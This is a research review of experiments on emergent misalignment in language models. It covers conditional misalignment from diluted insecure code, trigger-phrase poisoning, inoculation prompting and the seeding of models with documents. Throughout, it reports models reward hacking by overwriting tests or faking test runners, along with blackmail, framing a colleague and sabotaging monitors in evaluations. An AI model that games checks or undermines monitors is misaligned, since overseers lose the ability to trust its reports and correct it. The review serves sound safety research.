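Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested the effect of dilution by training OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. This was supervised fine-tuning, so they varied the share of bad examples in a fixed dataset, not how often the model itself misbehaved. They then asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and counted the misaligned answers. They asked each question with and without an instruction to write the answer as a Python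 string, a cue from the training data.

| Model | No cue, any mixture up to 90% insecure code | Cue, 20% insecure code | Cue, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

Both models looked almost normal without the cue, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, but with the cue they showed some misalignment even when only 5% were. Other hints of programming, such as a web application template, also triggered misalignment, so the models had not just memorized one phrase. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, showed the same pattern.

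Dilution did not weaken the misbehavior evenly. In the original study of emergent misalignment, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked coding. Compared with those figures, the mixture with 90% insecure code reduced the odds of a misaligned answer by a factor of about 6 with the cue and at least 60 without it. (The two studies used somewhat different prompts, so these factors are rough.)

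But nearly all of this change came from the first bit of dilution. Going from 90% insecure code to 20% reduced GPT-4o's odds of misalignment with the cue by only about another 14%. If rarity itself tied the behavior to its context, the effect should have grown as the bad examples became rarer. A likelier explanation is that the added chat taught the model to behave well in the situations that the questions without cues test. The same thing happened in the earlier example of hacks on tasks with visible tests, where failures elsewhere lowered the general weight and left most of the credit with the marker.

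A second dataset made the good and bad examples more alike. Every example was a recipe, and a recipe contained something poisonous only if the dish included fish or seafood. The poisonous recipes made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the data. At 20%, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions even at 10%, and did so more often at higher shares. Here a higher frequency did go with broader misbehavior, as the argument about shared features predicts.

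Individual questions didn't always follow the overall trend. When Dubiński and colleagues offered GPT-4o one wish with the coding cue present, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share of insecure code and then declined. They trained six models at each of three shares (20%, 50% and 90%) to check that this wasn't noise. But they describe their mixtures by share, so the number of insecure examples may have changed too.

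Souly and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of a behavior's share of the training data from the effect of the number of examples. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, and varied the amount of harmless data mixed with the poisoned examples. As in pretraining, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. The model seldom responded to phrases that only resembled the trigger, regardless of the amount of harmless data. But for every poisoned example, the dataset also contained a refusal of a harmful request without the trigger. These refusals could have kept the behavior narrow whatever the share of poisoned examples, much as ordinary chat did in the experiments with insecure code.

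The diluted models misbehaved in fewer contexts, but their misbehavior still covered a broad range of topics. Given the right cue, they gave harmful advice, endorsed extreme views and deceived users on topics unrelated to code. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment. They suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's overall tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that dilution mostly removes the overall change. A test without cues could therefore miss most of what a model had learned from rare bad examples.

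### Why narrow data can teach general features

Narrow training data can produce broad misbehavior on its own. A model trained only on insecure code also misbehaves outside programming. Soligo and colleagues, cited by Dubiński and colleagues, found that broad and narrow misalignment correspond to distinct directions in a model's internal representations and that fine-tuning learns the broad one by default. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that earlier work found it easier for harmful fine-tuning to move a model into a general misaligned mode than to confine the behavior to the training topic.

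One possible explanation is that pretraining data already includes a lot of text by and about malicious people. A single change that makes the model more like such a person would make every bad training example more likely. Learning to misbehave on only one topic would require an extra condition to keep the model's other behavior unchanged, and an undiluted dataset doesn't reward that condition. This corresponds to the numerical case with extractability, where a shared direction that is already strong gets most of the credit even from a single context.

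In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues looked for a less harmful way to fit the same narrow data. They varied the learning rate in cycles, which can push training out of one solution and into another, but this didn't clearly make the model less harmful at a similar or lower training loss. They acknowledge that they may never have reached a meaningfully different solution, and they trained only a small set of added weights instead of the whole network. They also found that the model's activations before fine-tuning explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in how well aligned its answers were afterward. Where the misbehavior spread therefore depended partly on how the model already represented the prompts.

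Askin and colleagues' results help define what counts as a different context. They built datasets for every combination of three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), then trained models on harmful answers from one combination at a time. Misalignment spread easily between topics but less easily between kinds of request. For example, a model that learned to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write misleading medical summaries. Training examples on many different topics may therefore offer little variety if they all make the same kind of request.

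Some prompts also leave little room for misbehavior. For example, a request to summarize a passage of mathematics has few harmful answers that make sense. Askin and colleagues had a language model rate, from the prompt alone, how much room each prompt left for misbehavior, and prompts with higher ratings produced more misaligned answers. A model's change in behavior can therefore look narrow because the test questions gave it few opportunities to misbehave.

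One experiment suggests that how often a behavior appears in earlier training affects how broadly it later generalizes. The researchers pretrained a small model from scratch on artificial tasks with two possible answers, one labeled aligned and the other misaligned, and taught it to give the aligned one. They then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers to one task in one domain. The change spread more widely across domains when the model had learned the task well. For a hard task, a larger share of misaligned examples in pretraining made it spread even further. Familiarity with a behavior may help later training generalize it, although the labels were arbitrary and the model learned by imitation throughout.

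### Frequent hacking without broad misalignment

In reinforcement learning, even very frequent misbehavior need not spread to other kinds of misbehavior, as Yudelson and Ivanov found with GPT-OSS-120b and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. They arranged the tasks to encourage exploration and changed the mix as the models mastered some of them, but didn't tell the models that exploits existed.

GPT-OSS and Kimi both came to hack frequently. Their methods included overwriting tests, printing the expected outputs and doing a slow calculation before the timer started. One environment had many tests that the model could neither overwrite nor treat as special cases, so the researchers expected the tasks there to require real reasoning. GPT-OSS got around the tests by replacing the program that ran the commands with one that always reported success. It often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, while the researchers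 never saw Kimi announce a hack.

The hacking carried over to some unfamiliar tasks, including a chess game against a strong program. In an environment where a model could speed up a calculation by using more processors than it was allowed, hacking increased steadily during training, and the model found exploits that the researchers hadn't anticipated. But scores on six tests of broader misalignment, from the Anthropic study the researchers were following up, stayed near zero, except on one test in which Kimi sometimes sabotaged a monitoring system, as it had before training. Both models were capable of broad misalignment, since they developed it when the researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code.

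Yudelson and Ivanov list several reasons for caution:

- They had trouble finding good settings for Kimi, which also hacked less at the start.
- Toward the end of its run, GPT-OSS began to produce random words in a few episodes. They discarded that part, but the underlying problem may have affected earlier checkpoints.
- Nearly all the environments involved software, so the hacks may have transferred best to similar tasks.
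- A small penalty on long answers may have discouraged the models from exploring new environments.
- Longer training or more runs might have produced a more general change.

A commenter on their post raised the further possibility that misalignment might appear only in prompts resembling the training tasks. The dilution experiments make this hard to dismiss, since GPT-4o also scored near zero on ordinary questions after training on 90% insecure code. Some of the six tests had the models work as agents, but an agentic prompt can still lack the cues that would trigger misalignment.

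*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports an attempt by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, to reproduce the Anthropic result with open models. The researchers trained two sizes of Olmo 3, a fully open model family, and two of GPT-OSS on programming problems with three known exploits. In one version, the prompt described the exploits, and in another, the models first trained on documents about them. Either method could itself affect what the models learned from hacking, which the next section discusses.

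Hacking was common in both versions, although GPT-OSS didn't learn it from the documents. Misalignment was much less consistent. The results below come from the Olmo runs that used documents, with two random seeds for each model. The average covers six tests. In the test about framing a colleague, a trading assistant can expand its role by inventing evidence of misconduct against a human. In the monitor test, the model can use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would detect misalignment.

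| Run | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, seed 1 | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, seed 2 | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 1 | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, seed 2 | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the most misaligned of these runs, framing a colleague accounted for more than four-fifths of the total misalignment score, so even a high average could reflect a change in one situation. The 7-billion-parameter model also became somewhat more misaligned in control runs without working exploits, which makes its increase less certain. In a third version, which accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120b learned to hack, but its misalignment score fell. For comparison, fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code, a standard way to produce broad misalignment, raised its average on these tests by only about 4 percentage points.

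Golechha and colleagues suspect that the way a model hacks affects how broadly training changes its behavior. With a stronger KL penalty, the Olmo models more often worked toward an honest solution in their written reasoning and then hacked anyway. The researchers suggest that such hacks are closer to memorized responses and therefore cause less misalignment. But the 7-billion-parameter model's average misalignment was 4.0% without the penalty and 4.3% with the strongest penalty reported for that model, which doesn't support the idea.

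A much smaller training set produced a clearer effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems with faulty tests. There were only two kinds of exploit, and the prompt hinted at them. Training went through the problems once, in 24 updates, and runs that learned to hack were hacking nearly 100% of the time by the end. Misalignment rose as hacking became more frequent, but did not rise in runs that never learned to hack. Across five runs, the combined score on ten measures of misalignment ranged from 0.25 to 0.36.

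Two exploits and about a hundred problems thus led to clear misalignment in one model, while dozens of environments and a wide range of exploits led to almost none in two others. The models, prompts and tests all differed, so we can't conclude from this contrast that variety prevented broad misalignment. The results do show that a high hacking rate isn't enough to cause it. Even if a model remains otherwise normal when amplification raises a rare hack to nearly 100% of episodes, the rare version might still have had broader effects in another model or with other exploits.

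### A motive or a toolkit

The theory and the experiments disagree most about the effect of variety. *Physics of RL* predicts that enough environments favor a general motive, while Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied hacks may produce only a toolkit of hacks. They call their explanation somewhat post hoc, find it hard to distinguish from too little training, and doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's. They had also expected hacks that a model can't memorize to generalize better, because using them requires reasoning about each task. But most published cases of broad misalignment involved memorizable hacks.

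Højmark and colleagues measured increased sensitivity to graders in a reward-hacking GPT-OSS-120b, which suggests a more general motive. Redwood Research supplied that model and a reward-hacking Kimi K2.5, and these may be the models that Yudelson and Ivanov describe. Højmark and colleagues used documents to convince some copies of each model that the grader preferred one coding style and the user preferred the opposite, and convinced other copies of the reverse. The increase was much smaller for Kimi. On short Python tasks, the effect of these beliefs on coding style rose from 0 to 7 percentage points for Kimi and from 29 to 83 for GPT-OSS.

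The documents never mentioned the exploits the models had learned, so memorized tricks can't easily account for the result in GPT-OSS. Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader. However, all the tests involved coding, so the tendency may be limited to tasks like those in training. A model with this tendency could also score near zero for blackmail or sabotage, because trying to satisfy a grader doesn't require malice.

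A small extension of the numerical case shows how variety could lead to either outcome. Suppose training reinforces k hacks, divided equally among h kinds. The feature for each kind then accumulates k/h units of credit. If a general feature, such as looking for what the grader checks, is active in a fraction g of these episodes, it accumulates g · k units. The general feature ends up stronger than any single trick if

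g · h > 1.

The general feature needs to be active in more than 5% of the hacks if there are 20 kinds, and in more than half if there are two. More variety therefore favors a general motive, as long as the model searches for exploits reasonably often. If it nearly always tries the first trick it comes up with, g is close to zero, and training produces a toolkit of separate tricks even when there are many kinds of hack. *Physics of RL* has a similar condition, with environments in place of kinds of hack.

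The difference between the two reward hackers fits this picture. Redwood Research told Højmark and colleagues that GPT-OSS showed more explicit reasoning about reward than Kimi, and only GPT-OSS became much more sensitive to the grader. With only two models, the match could be a coincidence, but it is a reason to record how often a model thinks about the grader when it hacks, as well as how often it hacks.

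Varied training could also produce several goals instead of a single general one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that agents trained on more diverse sets of features pursued more goals. Such an agent might have no common motive behind its goals.

### An experiment with matched counts

None of these reinforcement-learning experiments changed a behavior's rate while holding its count and variety fixed. A direct test would reinforce a harmless shortcut 400 times in a run of 40,000 episodes. Half the runs would spread those 400 episodes evenly, for a rate of 1%. The other half would put them all in one block of 1,000 episodes, for a rate of 40% within that block. Every run would contain the same 39,600 ordinary episodes. Researchers would test each rate with the shortcut appearing in either 4 or 400 distinct contexts.

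The table below shows the four conditions for training with batches of 100 episodes. The last column, from the numerical case, shows how much the shortcut's log-probability changes in a new context relative to a trained one.

| Rate | Contexts | Reinforcements per context | Shortcuts per batch | Predicted change in new contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout | 4 | 100 | 1 in each of 400 batches | 80% |
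| 1% throughout | 400 | 1 | 1 in each of 400 batches | 99.8% |
| 40% in one block | 4 | 100 | 40 in each of 10 batches | 80% |
| 40% in one block | 400 | 1 | 40 in each of 10 batches | 99.8% |

The numerical case predicts that variety affects how broadly the shortcut generalizes, but rate does not. If gradient descent credits common behavior to more general features because of its rate, the shortcut should generalize more broadly from the block than from the spread-out episodes. If features that serve only one behavior fade between uses, as Pope's hypothesis implies, spreading the episodes out should make the shortcut generalize more broadly.

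Researchers should set the shortcut's rate through the number of tasks that permit it, because a prompt that invites the shortcut would also change the context and perhaps the motive. On each task that permits the shortcut, they could sample attempts from the current model until one uses it, then train on that attempt with an advantage of 1. This keeps the number of shortcut attempts trained on, and their advantage, the same in every condition. GRPO would make this harder because the advantage it gives each success depends on how many other attempts at the same task succeed.

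If the model can try the shortcut on ordinary tasks and fail, it will learn from these failures where the shortcut doesn't work, and the number of failures may differ between conditions. One version of the experiment should therefore make the shortcut impossible on ordinary tasks, to isolate the effect of rate. A second should make it possible but useless there, as it often is in real training. If rate matters only in the second version, the cause would be that training corrects the shortcut in other contexts, which also seems the best explanation of the results with diluted chat data.

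The position of the block could also matter. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chats, misalignment with the coding cue fell to 0.41%, but it stayed above 20% when they mixed the two, with insecure code making up one-fifth of the data. Centering the block in the run would give the reinforced episodes the same average timing in every condition. Researchers could also test the model right after the block and again at the end of the run, to distinguish what it learned from what it later forgot. Repeating the experiment with plain gradient descent would show whether any effect of rate comes from how Adam scales updates.

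The tests should present the shortcut in familiar contexts, with and without the training cues, and in new contexts. Changes spread more easily across topics than across kinds of request, so the 400 contexts should include different kinds of request. Some tests should also offer different shortcuts, to detect a general motive that testing only the original shortcut would miss. Comparing changes in log-odds would be fairer than comparing percentages, which can't rise much further once a behavior is nearly universal.

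Many runs would be necessary because results can vary widely between seeds. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiment, two seeds of the same model framed a colleague 65% and 39% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one between-seed standard deviation between two conditions, researchers would need about 17 runs per condition, or 68 for all four conditions. Using a small model and a harmless shortcut would make that many runs practical. If the two rates gave the same balance between familiar and new contexts, researchers could use a common behavior to study how broadly a rare one generalizes, as long as they matched the contexts. If the block led to broader learning, amplified experiments would tend to exaggerate how far rare misbehavior spreads.

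## Does the same action teach the same thing in a different context?

An amplified run may mostly repeat the same reinforcement, as the counterargument implies, but that depends on what counts as the same behavior. Two episodes might share only the final action, such as returning hardcoded test results. They might also share the reasoning the model wrote before acting, or both that reasoning and the prompt.

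If the model's output y to a prompt x consists of reasoning c followed by an action a, the gradient in the policy-gradient update has two parts:

∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ log π(c | x) + ∇ log π(a | x, c).

The grader may score only the action, but the advantage multiplies the gradient for both the reasoning and the action. The same hack therefore produces a different update when it follows different reasoning. The same text also produces a different update under a different prompt, because the prompt changes which features are active.

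The claim that an episode's gradient doesn't depend on how common the behavior is elsewhere is therefore safest when "the same behavior" means the same prompt, reasoning and action. Amplifying a behavior often changes at least one of the three. A prompt that invites hacking changes the prompt and probably the reasoning. Training on demonstrations or documents can leave the prompt unchanged, but it changes the model and therefore the reasoning the model is likely to write. Adding more tasks where the hack works comes closest to keeping everything else the same.

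### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting is a way of training a model on bad behavior without making it bad in general. The training prompt asks for the behavior or presents it as acceptable, and developers remove that text before they use the model. In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), the training responses were all in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained with the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" wrote in capital letters but still answered in English once the prompt was removed.

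Jose and Stastny tested the method in reinforcement learning, on the coding problems with faulty tests that they used to teach Llama to hack. Every training prompt described two tricks: ending the program before any test ran and hardcoding the expected outputs. In one inoculation prompt, they added that passing the grading script was the only goal. In another, they asked the model to hack whenever it could, saying that this was aligned behavior and would help the developers understand their environments.

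The inoculated models also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores stayed close to those of models that never hacked, unlike those of models that hacked under the ordinary prompt. The same kinds of hack, reinforced until they were common, had different side effects depending on a few sentences in the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it trained, so the effect may depend on the model or the tasks.

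A variation on the two-action case shows how a prompt could have this effect. Suppose a model hacks 1% of the time under a neutral prompt and 50% of the time under an inviting one, and training under either prompt continues until it hacks 99% of the time. Training must raise the hack's logit by 9.2 under the neutral prompt but only 4.6 under the inviting one, because the inviting prompt already raises it by the other 4.6. The hack rate after researchers remove the inviting prompt depends on how much of the increase from training comes from features that are active without that prompt.

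| Training prompt | Credit to features active without the inviting prompt | Final hack rate under a neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | All | 99% |
| Inviting | All | 50% |
| Inviting | Half | 9% |
| Inviting | None | 1% |

Using a prompt to elicit a hack during training can therefore reduce how much the model learns to hack elsewhere, even though it hacks much more often from the first step. In the extreme case, the prompt already elicits the hack almost every time, so training has almost nothing left to reinforce.

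*Alex Mallen's Shortform* suggests that much of the credit might go to the prompt when a model trains on-policy, meaning on its own current outputs. If a well-behaved model hacks only after a prompt that invites hacking, the prompt probably caused the hack, so reinforcement may strengthen the connection between the two. Researchers could instead sample the hack under a prompt that asks for good behavior and add the invitation only when they compute the update. The hack would then have arisen without the invitation, so there is less reason to expect the invitation to get the credit. Mallen offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

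Researchers disagree about why inoculation works. A team in a program run by Anthropic developed the method independently of Tan and colleagues and described it in a post also titled *Inoculation prompting*. In a comment on that post, one member of the team said they had at first expected the prompt to work by making the bad behavior count as following instructions. The member now thinks the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen a reward-hacking persona. This explanation applies most directly to training on fixed examples, because in on-policy training the prompted model writes the examples itself.

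### Seeding with documents

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before reinforcement learning, without changing the training prompt. They wrote about 56,000 synthetic documents (some 200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as helping developers find and fix weaknesses. They trained Llama on an equal mixture of these documents and ordinary text, then ran the same reinforcement learning four times.

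The seeded model had accepted the message by every test of its stated beliefs. It described hacking more favorably than the original model did, kept this view when another model argued against it, and approved more of its own hacks. But after learning to hack, it was more misaligned than the unseeded model. The four seeded runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure, and the five unseeded runs scored between 0.25 and 0.36. There are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five, and the actual division gave the largest difference, so the p-value is 0.008.

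Seeding also made hacking start earlier and more reliably, with nearly every run hacking after 10 to 15 steps. Jose and Stastny give a good reason to doubt that more frequent hacking caused the extra misalignment. In both conditions, the runs that hacked reached a rate of about 100%, where GRPO has almost nothing left to reinforce. Each run therefore went through roughly one transition from rare to common hacking, whether early or late. Misalignment in the seeded runs also stayed flat after hacking saturated.

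In the two-action case, raising the probability of a hack from 1% to 99% takes a change of 9.2 in its logit, while raising it from 10% to 99% takes only 6.8. A model that starts with a higher rate of hacking needs less reinforcement to reach the same final rate, so from frequency alone we would expect a smaller change in the seeded model.

Part of the difference existed before reinforcement learning. On the test where a model can use blackmail to stop a monitoring system, the documents alone raised misalignment from about 0 to about 0.9. Leaving out that test gives a fairer estimate of what training on hacks added.

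| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to hack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
| Llama after the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

The increase was about four times as large in the seeded model. When the seeded model trained on a version of the tasks without exploits, its score rose only to 0.334, so most of the increase came from learning to hack rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

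Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents, despite their approving tone, strengthened the model's existing association between hacking and misalignment. In another experiment, they showed that documents can change what a model learns from hacking. They wrote roughly 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems that hack also tend to judge actions by their consequences. After reinforcement learning on the same coding problems, a model trained on these documents gave consequentialist reasons for its ethical choices much more often. Neither the documents nor the hacking had a comparable effect alone.

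That result shows that seeding a model to study a rare hack can overstate the misalignment that would follow from the same hack in an unseeded model. The seeded model's ethical reasoning looked almost normal until it learned to hack, so testing it between seeding and reinforcement learning would not have revealed the effect. Seeding simultaneously changes the hack's frequency, the model's knowledge of it and the ideas the model connects with it. The experiment with approving documents can't separate the effects of these changes, and it used only one model and one set of tasks.

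Using fewer documents may not solve the problem. When Jose and Stastny also reduced the documents to 10% and 1% of the mixture, misalignment before reinforcement learning rose slightly.

### Honest answers with suspicious reasoning

The written reasoning can affect what a model learns even when the final action is what the developer wanted. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. To pass that test, a solution had to treat its input as a special case. The model did this 28% of the time when the system prompt encouraged it.

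The researchers then discarded the hacks and fine-tuned the model on 146 honest solutions, which they checked partly by hand. When they kept the encouraging prompt during training, the model hacked less afterward. When they removed it, the model hacked more than before on new problems of the same kind, even though it had trained on no hacks.

Azarbal and colleagues attribute much of this to the reasoning that came with the honest solutions. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. In some, the model considered working around the wrong test before solving the problem properly. The model had these thoughts in response to the encouraging prompt's instruction, so training on them with the prompt removed taught it to have them without being instructed.

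The split gradient makes this less paradoxical. The overall hack rate is the chance that the model considers a hack times the chance that it then goes through with it. Suppose a model considers hacking in 10% of its attempts and goes through with it half the time, for a hack rate of 5%. If training makes it consider hacking in 40% of attempts but go through with it only 25% of the time, the hack rate doubles to 10%, even though the model is now half as likely to hack when it considers doing so.

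The effect should be different in a model that already thinks about hacking most of the time, because training can't make those thoughts much more common but can still teach the model to answer honestly. The results with other models fit this. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest solutions without the encouraging prompt increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had high hack rates to begin with. The starting hack rates could plausibly explain these opposite effects, although the models differ in other ways too.

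A model can acquire traits from another model's outputs through patterns with no visible meaning, but this is thought to work mainly between models with a common origin. In every model that Azarbal and colleagues tried, not only GPT-4o-mini, removing the encouraging prompt led to more hacking than keeping it, so such patterns probably don't explain the whole effect. They may explain why the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself.

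Commenters on the post pointed out several gaps. The most important is that nobody trained a model on the honest answers without the reasoning, which would show directly whether the reasoning caused the increase. Commenters also questioned a comparison between two runs. Training on honest solutions without the encouraging prompt produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks, but the run on hacks kept the prompt. The prompt may have acted as an inoculation, which would make that run a weak baseline.

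A further comment distinguished the reasoning a model writes from the computation that produces its answer. Training makes the written reasoning more likely, but it may do so by strengthening whichever internal features most easily produce that text, which may not be the features that originally produced it. The experiment supports the claim that written reasoning affects generalization, but it doesn't show whether training on two hacks with the same written reasoning and different hidden motives would teach the model different things.

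The experiment used supervised training on a small dataset, and Azarbal and colleagues don't think the mechanism explains why current models hack. But it matters for researchers who amplify hacking. If they generate demonstrations with a prompt that encourages hacks and then leave that prompt out of the training data, they also teach the model to think about hacking unasked. Training on hacks that arise by accident, as EleutherAI's early exploits seemed to, wouldn't teach the model to do this.

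### Behavior tied to the training prompt

The main objection to the evidence from inoculation is that the method changes the prompt between training and testing. A model could learn the bad behavior in full but show it only when the prompt resembles the training prompt. Riché and Warncke (2026) call this conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. If conditionalization explained the whole effect, inoculation would provide little evidence about whether a prompt changes the meaning of an action, because any fixed sentence in the training prompt would work equally well.

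To test this, Riché and Warncke repeated seven earlier experiments with irrelevant training prompts, such as a fact about honey or Venus. In five of them, the irrelevant prompts noticeably suppressed at least one trait. Inoculation prompts also often suppressed traits that the researchers wanted to keep. Replacing the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings usually brought the wanted traits back, but in many cases it also brought back the unwanted ones. Riché and Warncke used small models and one random seed per result, and couldn't say how much of the benefit of inoculation comes from conditionalization. They still think that inoculation mainly affects the targeted trait when it works well.

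Other experiments confirm that inoculated models can keep much of the bad behavior. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on five kinds of bad advice with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Some of the increase could come from the models obeying the prompt's instruction to be malicious.

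Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the same prompt while training it on insecure code. The trained model gave misaligned answers even when the system prompt asked for a direct, honest assistant, while the original GPT-4.1 did not, so obedience can't explain the results. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code that users had requested for teaching. The model seemed aligned on ordinary questions, but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect.

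A method that inoculates through earlier training has the same weakness. It first teaches a model an invented word for a kind of quarantine, then uses the word in the prompts for training on risky advice. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that after the training on risky advice, every tested cue resembling those prompts, such as a mention of "quarantine mode", raised misalignment. The cues had no effect before that training.

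Kwon and colleagues also studied which prompts bring the behavior back. For each test prompt, they compared the model's internal activations just before it answered with its average activations on the training examples. This similarity predicted the rate of misaligned answers with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 in the two sizes of model, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the prompts' texts. These are only correlations, but they suggest that two contexts count as the same when the model is in a similar internal state. The representation part of the neural tangent kernel also compares activations rather than wording. A researcher therefore can't tell from the text alone whether an amplified prompt puts the model in a similar state to the ordinary one.

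There is also evidence that inoculation does more than link bad behavior to a prompt. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* applied it to three 6.9-billion-parameter models, and the strongest prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that elicited the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. If the model had only linked the bad behavior to the prompt, all of that behavior should have returned.

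Conditionalization also explains Jose and Stastny's result less completely. Their uninoculated hackers also trained under a fixed prompt, which described the two tricks, and were tested for misalignment in different scenarios. The context therefore changed greatly between training and testing for both groups, but only the uninoculated group became clearly more misaligned. The wording of the inoculation prompts must have mattered, although the inoculated models might still misbehave if given those prompts again.

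On-policy training seems to reduce hidden misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on such answers under the same prompt. With that prompt present, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own wrong answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. This agrees with Mallen's hypothesis, although on-policy training didn't help every model. Keeping the reasoning in the training data also helped, cutting DeepSeek-V3.1's misalignment under the training prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. The reasoning may have given the wrong answers an innocent explanation, such as that the user had asked for them.

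In these experiments, training on bad answers left the model safer when the reasoning gave an innocent explanation for them. In the experiments of Azarbal and colleagues, honest answers were less safe to train on when the reasoning considered a hack. An action's effect on the model therefore depends on the reasoning that accompanies it, which the hack rate doesn't measure.

### More opportunities or a different prompt

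Giving a model more tasks that allow a hack, as in the experiment with matched counts, leaves the prompt, the reasoning and the starting model roughly the same. Using a prompt, demonstrations or documents to make the model hack more often also changes what training reinforces, even when the number of hacks is the same.

Adding opportunities can raise the hack rate only up to a limit. If a model uses a hack once in 10,000 chances, its hack rate can't start above 0.01%, even if every task allows the hack. Researchers who need a higher rate have to change the prompt or the model, and then need to know how much that change itself affects the result.

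Researchers can test this by varying the prompt and the hacking rate separately. Suppose a model hacks on 2% of vulnerable tasks under a neutral prompt and on 50% under an inviting one. Researchers can match the overall hacking rates under the two prompts by changing the share of tasks that are vulnerable.

| Prompt | Hack rate on vulnerable tasks | Share of tasks that are vulnerable | Overall hack rate |
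|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Neutral | 2% | 50% | 1% |
| Inviting | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Inviting | 50% | 2% | 1% |

The hack rate rises during training, so researchers would need to keep reducing the share of vulnerable tasks to hold the overall rate steady. They would also need the same controls as in the experiment with matched counts. If the models differed between prompts but not between rates, the prompt would explain the difference. If they differed between rates under both prompts, frequency itself would matter. A third prompt with an irrelevant sentence would measure conditionalization. Researchers should test each model both with and without its training prompt.

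The same design works for seeding, with a seeded and an unseeded model in place of the two prompts. The seeded model would get fewer vulnerable tasks, so that both models hacked equally often overall. If Jose and Stastny's seeded runs had still been more misaligned under these conditions, the cause would be the documents rather than the hack rate.

An experiment requiring fewer resources could separate the effects of the prompt and the reasoning. Researchers would collect hacks under the neutral and inviting prompts, then train fresh copies of the model on each set under each prompt. If the two sets taught different things even when both were trained under the neutral prompt, the difference would have to come from what the model wrote. Matching the final actions in the two sets would narrow the source to the reasoning.

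## Does early training leave a lasting mark?

Making a behavior more common usually also makes training reinforce it earlier. This head start affects the final model only if later training doesn't erase it. In the softmax toy model, one action's lead over another with equal reward grows without limit, but an action with higher reward always overtakes the others eventually. Real networks may differ on both points.

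### Goals learned in sequence

The most systematic evidence comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, in which Brown and Young trained small agents to find an object in a randomly generated eight-by-eight maze. The object was a cross, diamond, plus or ring in black, red or blue. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Each agent was an image-processing network that started from random weights and learned with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method.

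Brown and Young trained twelve agents for 3 million steps, each on one goal. They then made copies of each agent and trained one copy on each red or black object for another 3 million steps, which produced 96 two-stage agents. They tested all 108 agents in 276 environments, each with a different pair of objects, and recorded which object the agent reached first over 100 episodes. Some of the objects had a color or shape that was never part of a training goal.

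Training never required the agents to choose between two goals, but their choices were mostly consistent. The researchers gave each object a preference score for each agent, much like a chess rating, and fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time. (This figure leaves out near-ties and includes 190 further agents that trained with a distracting object in the maze.)

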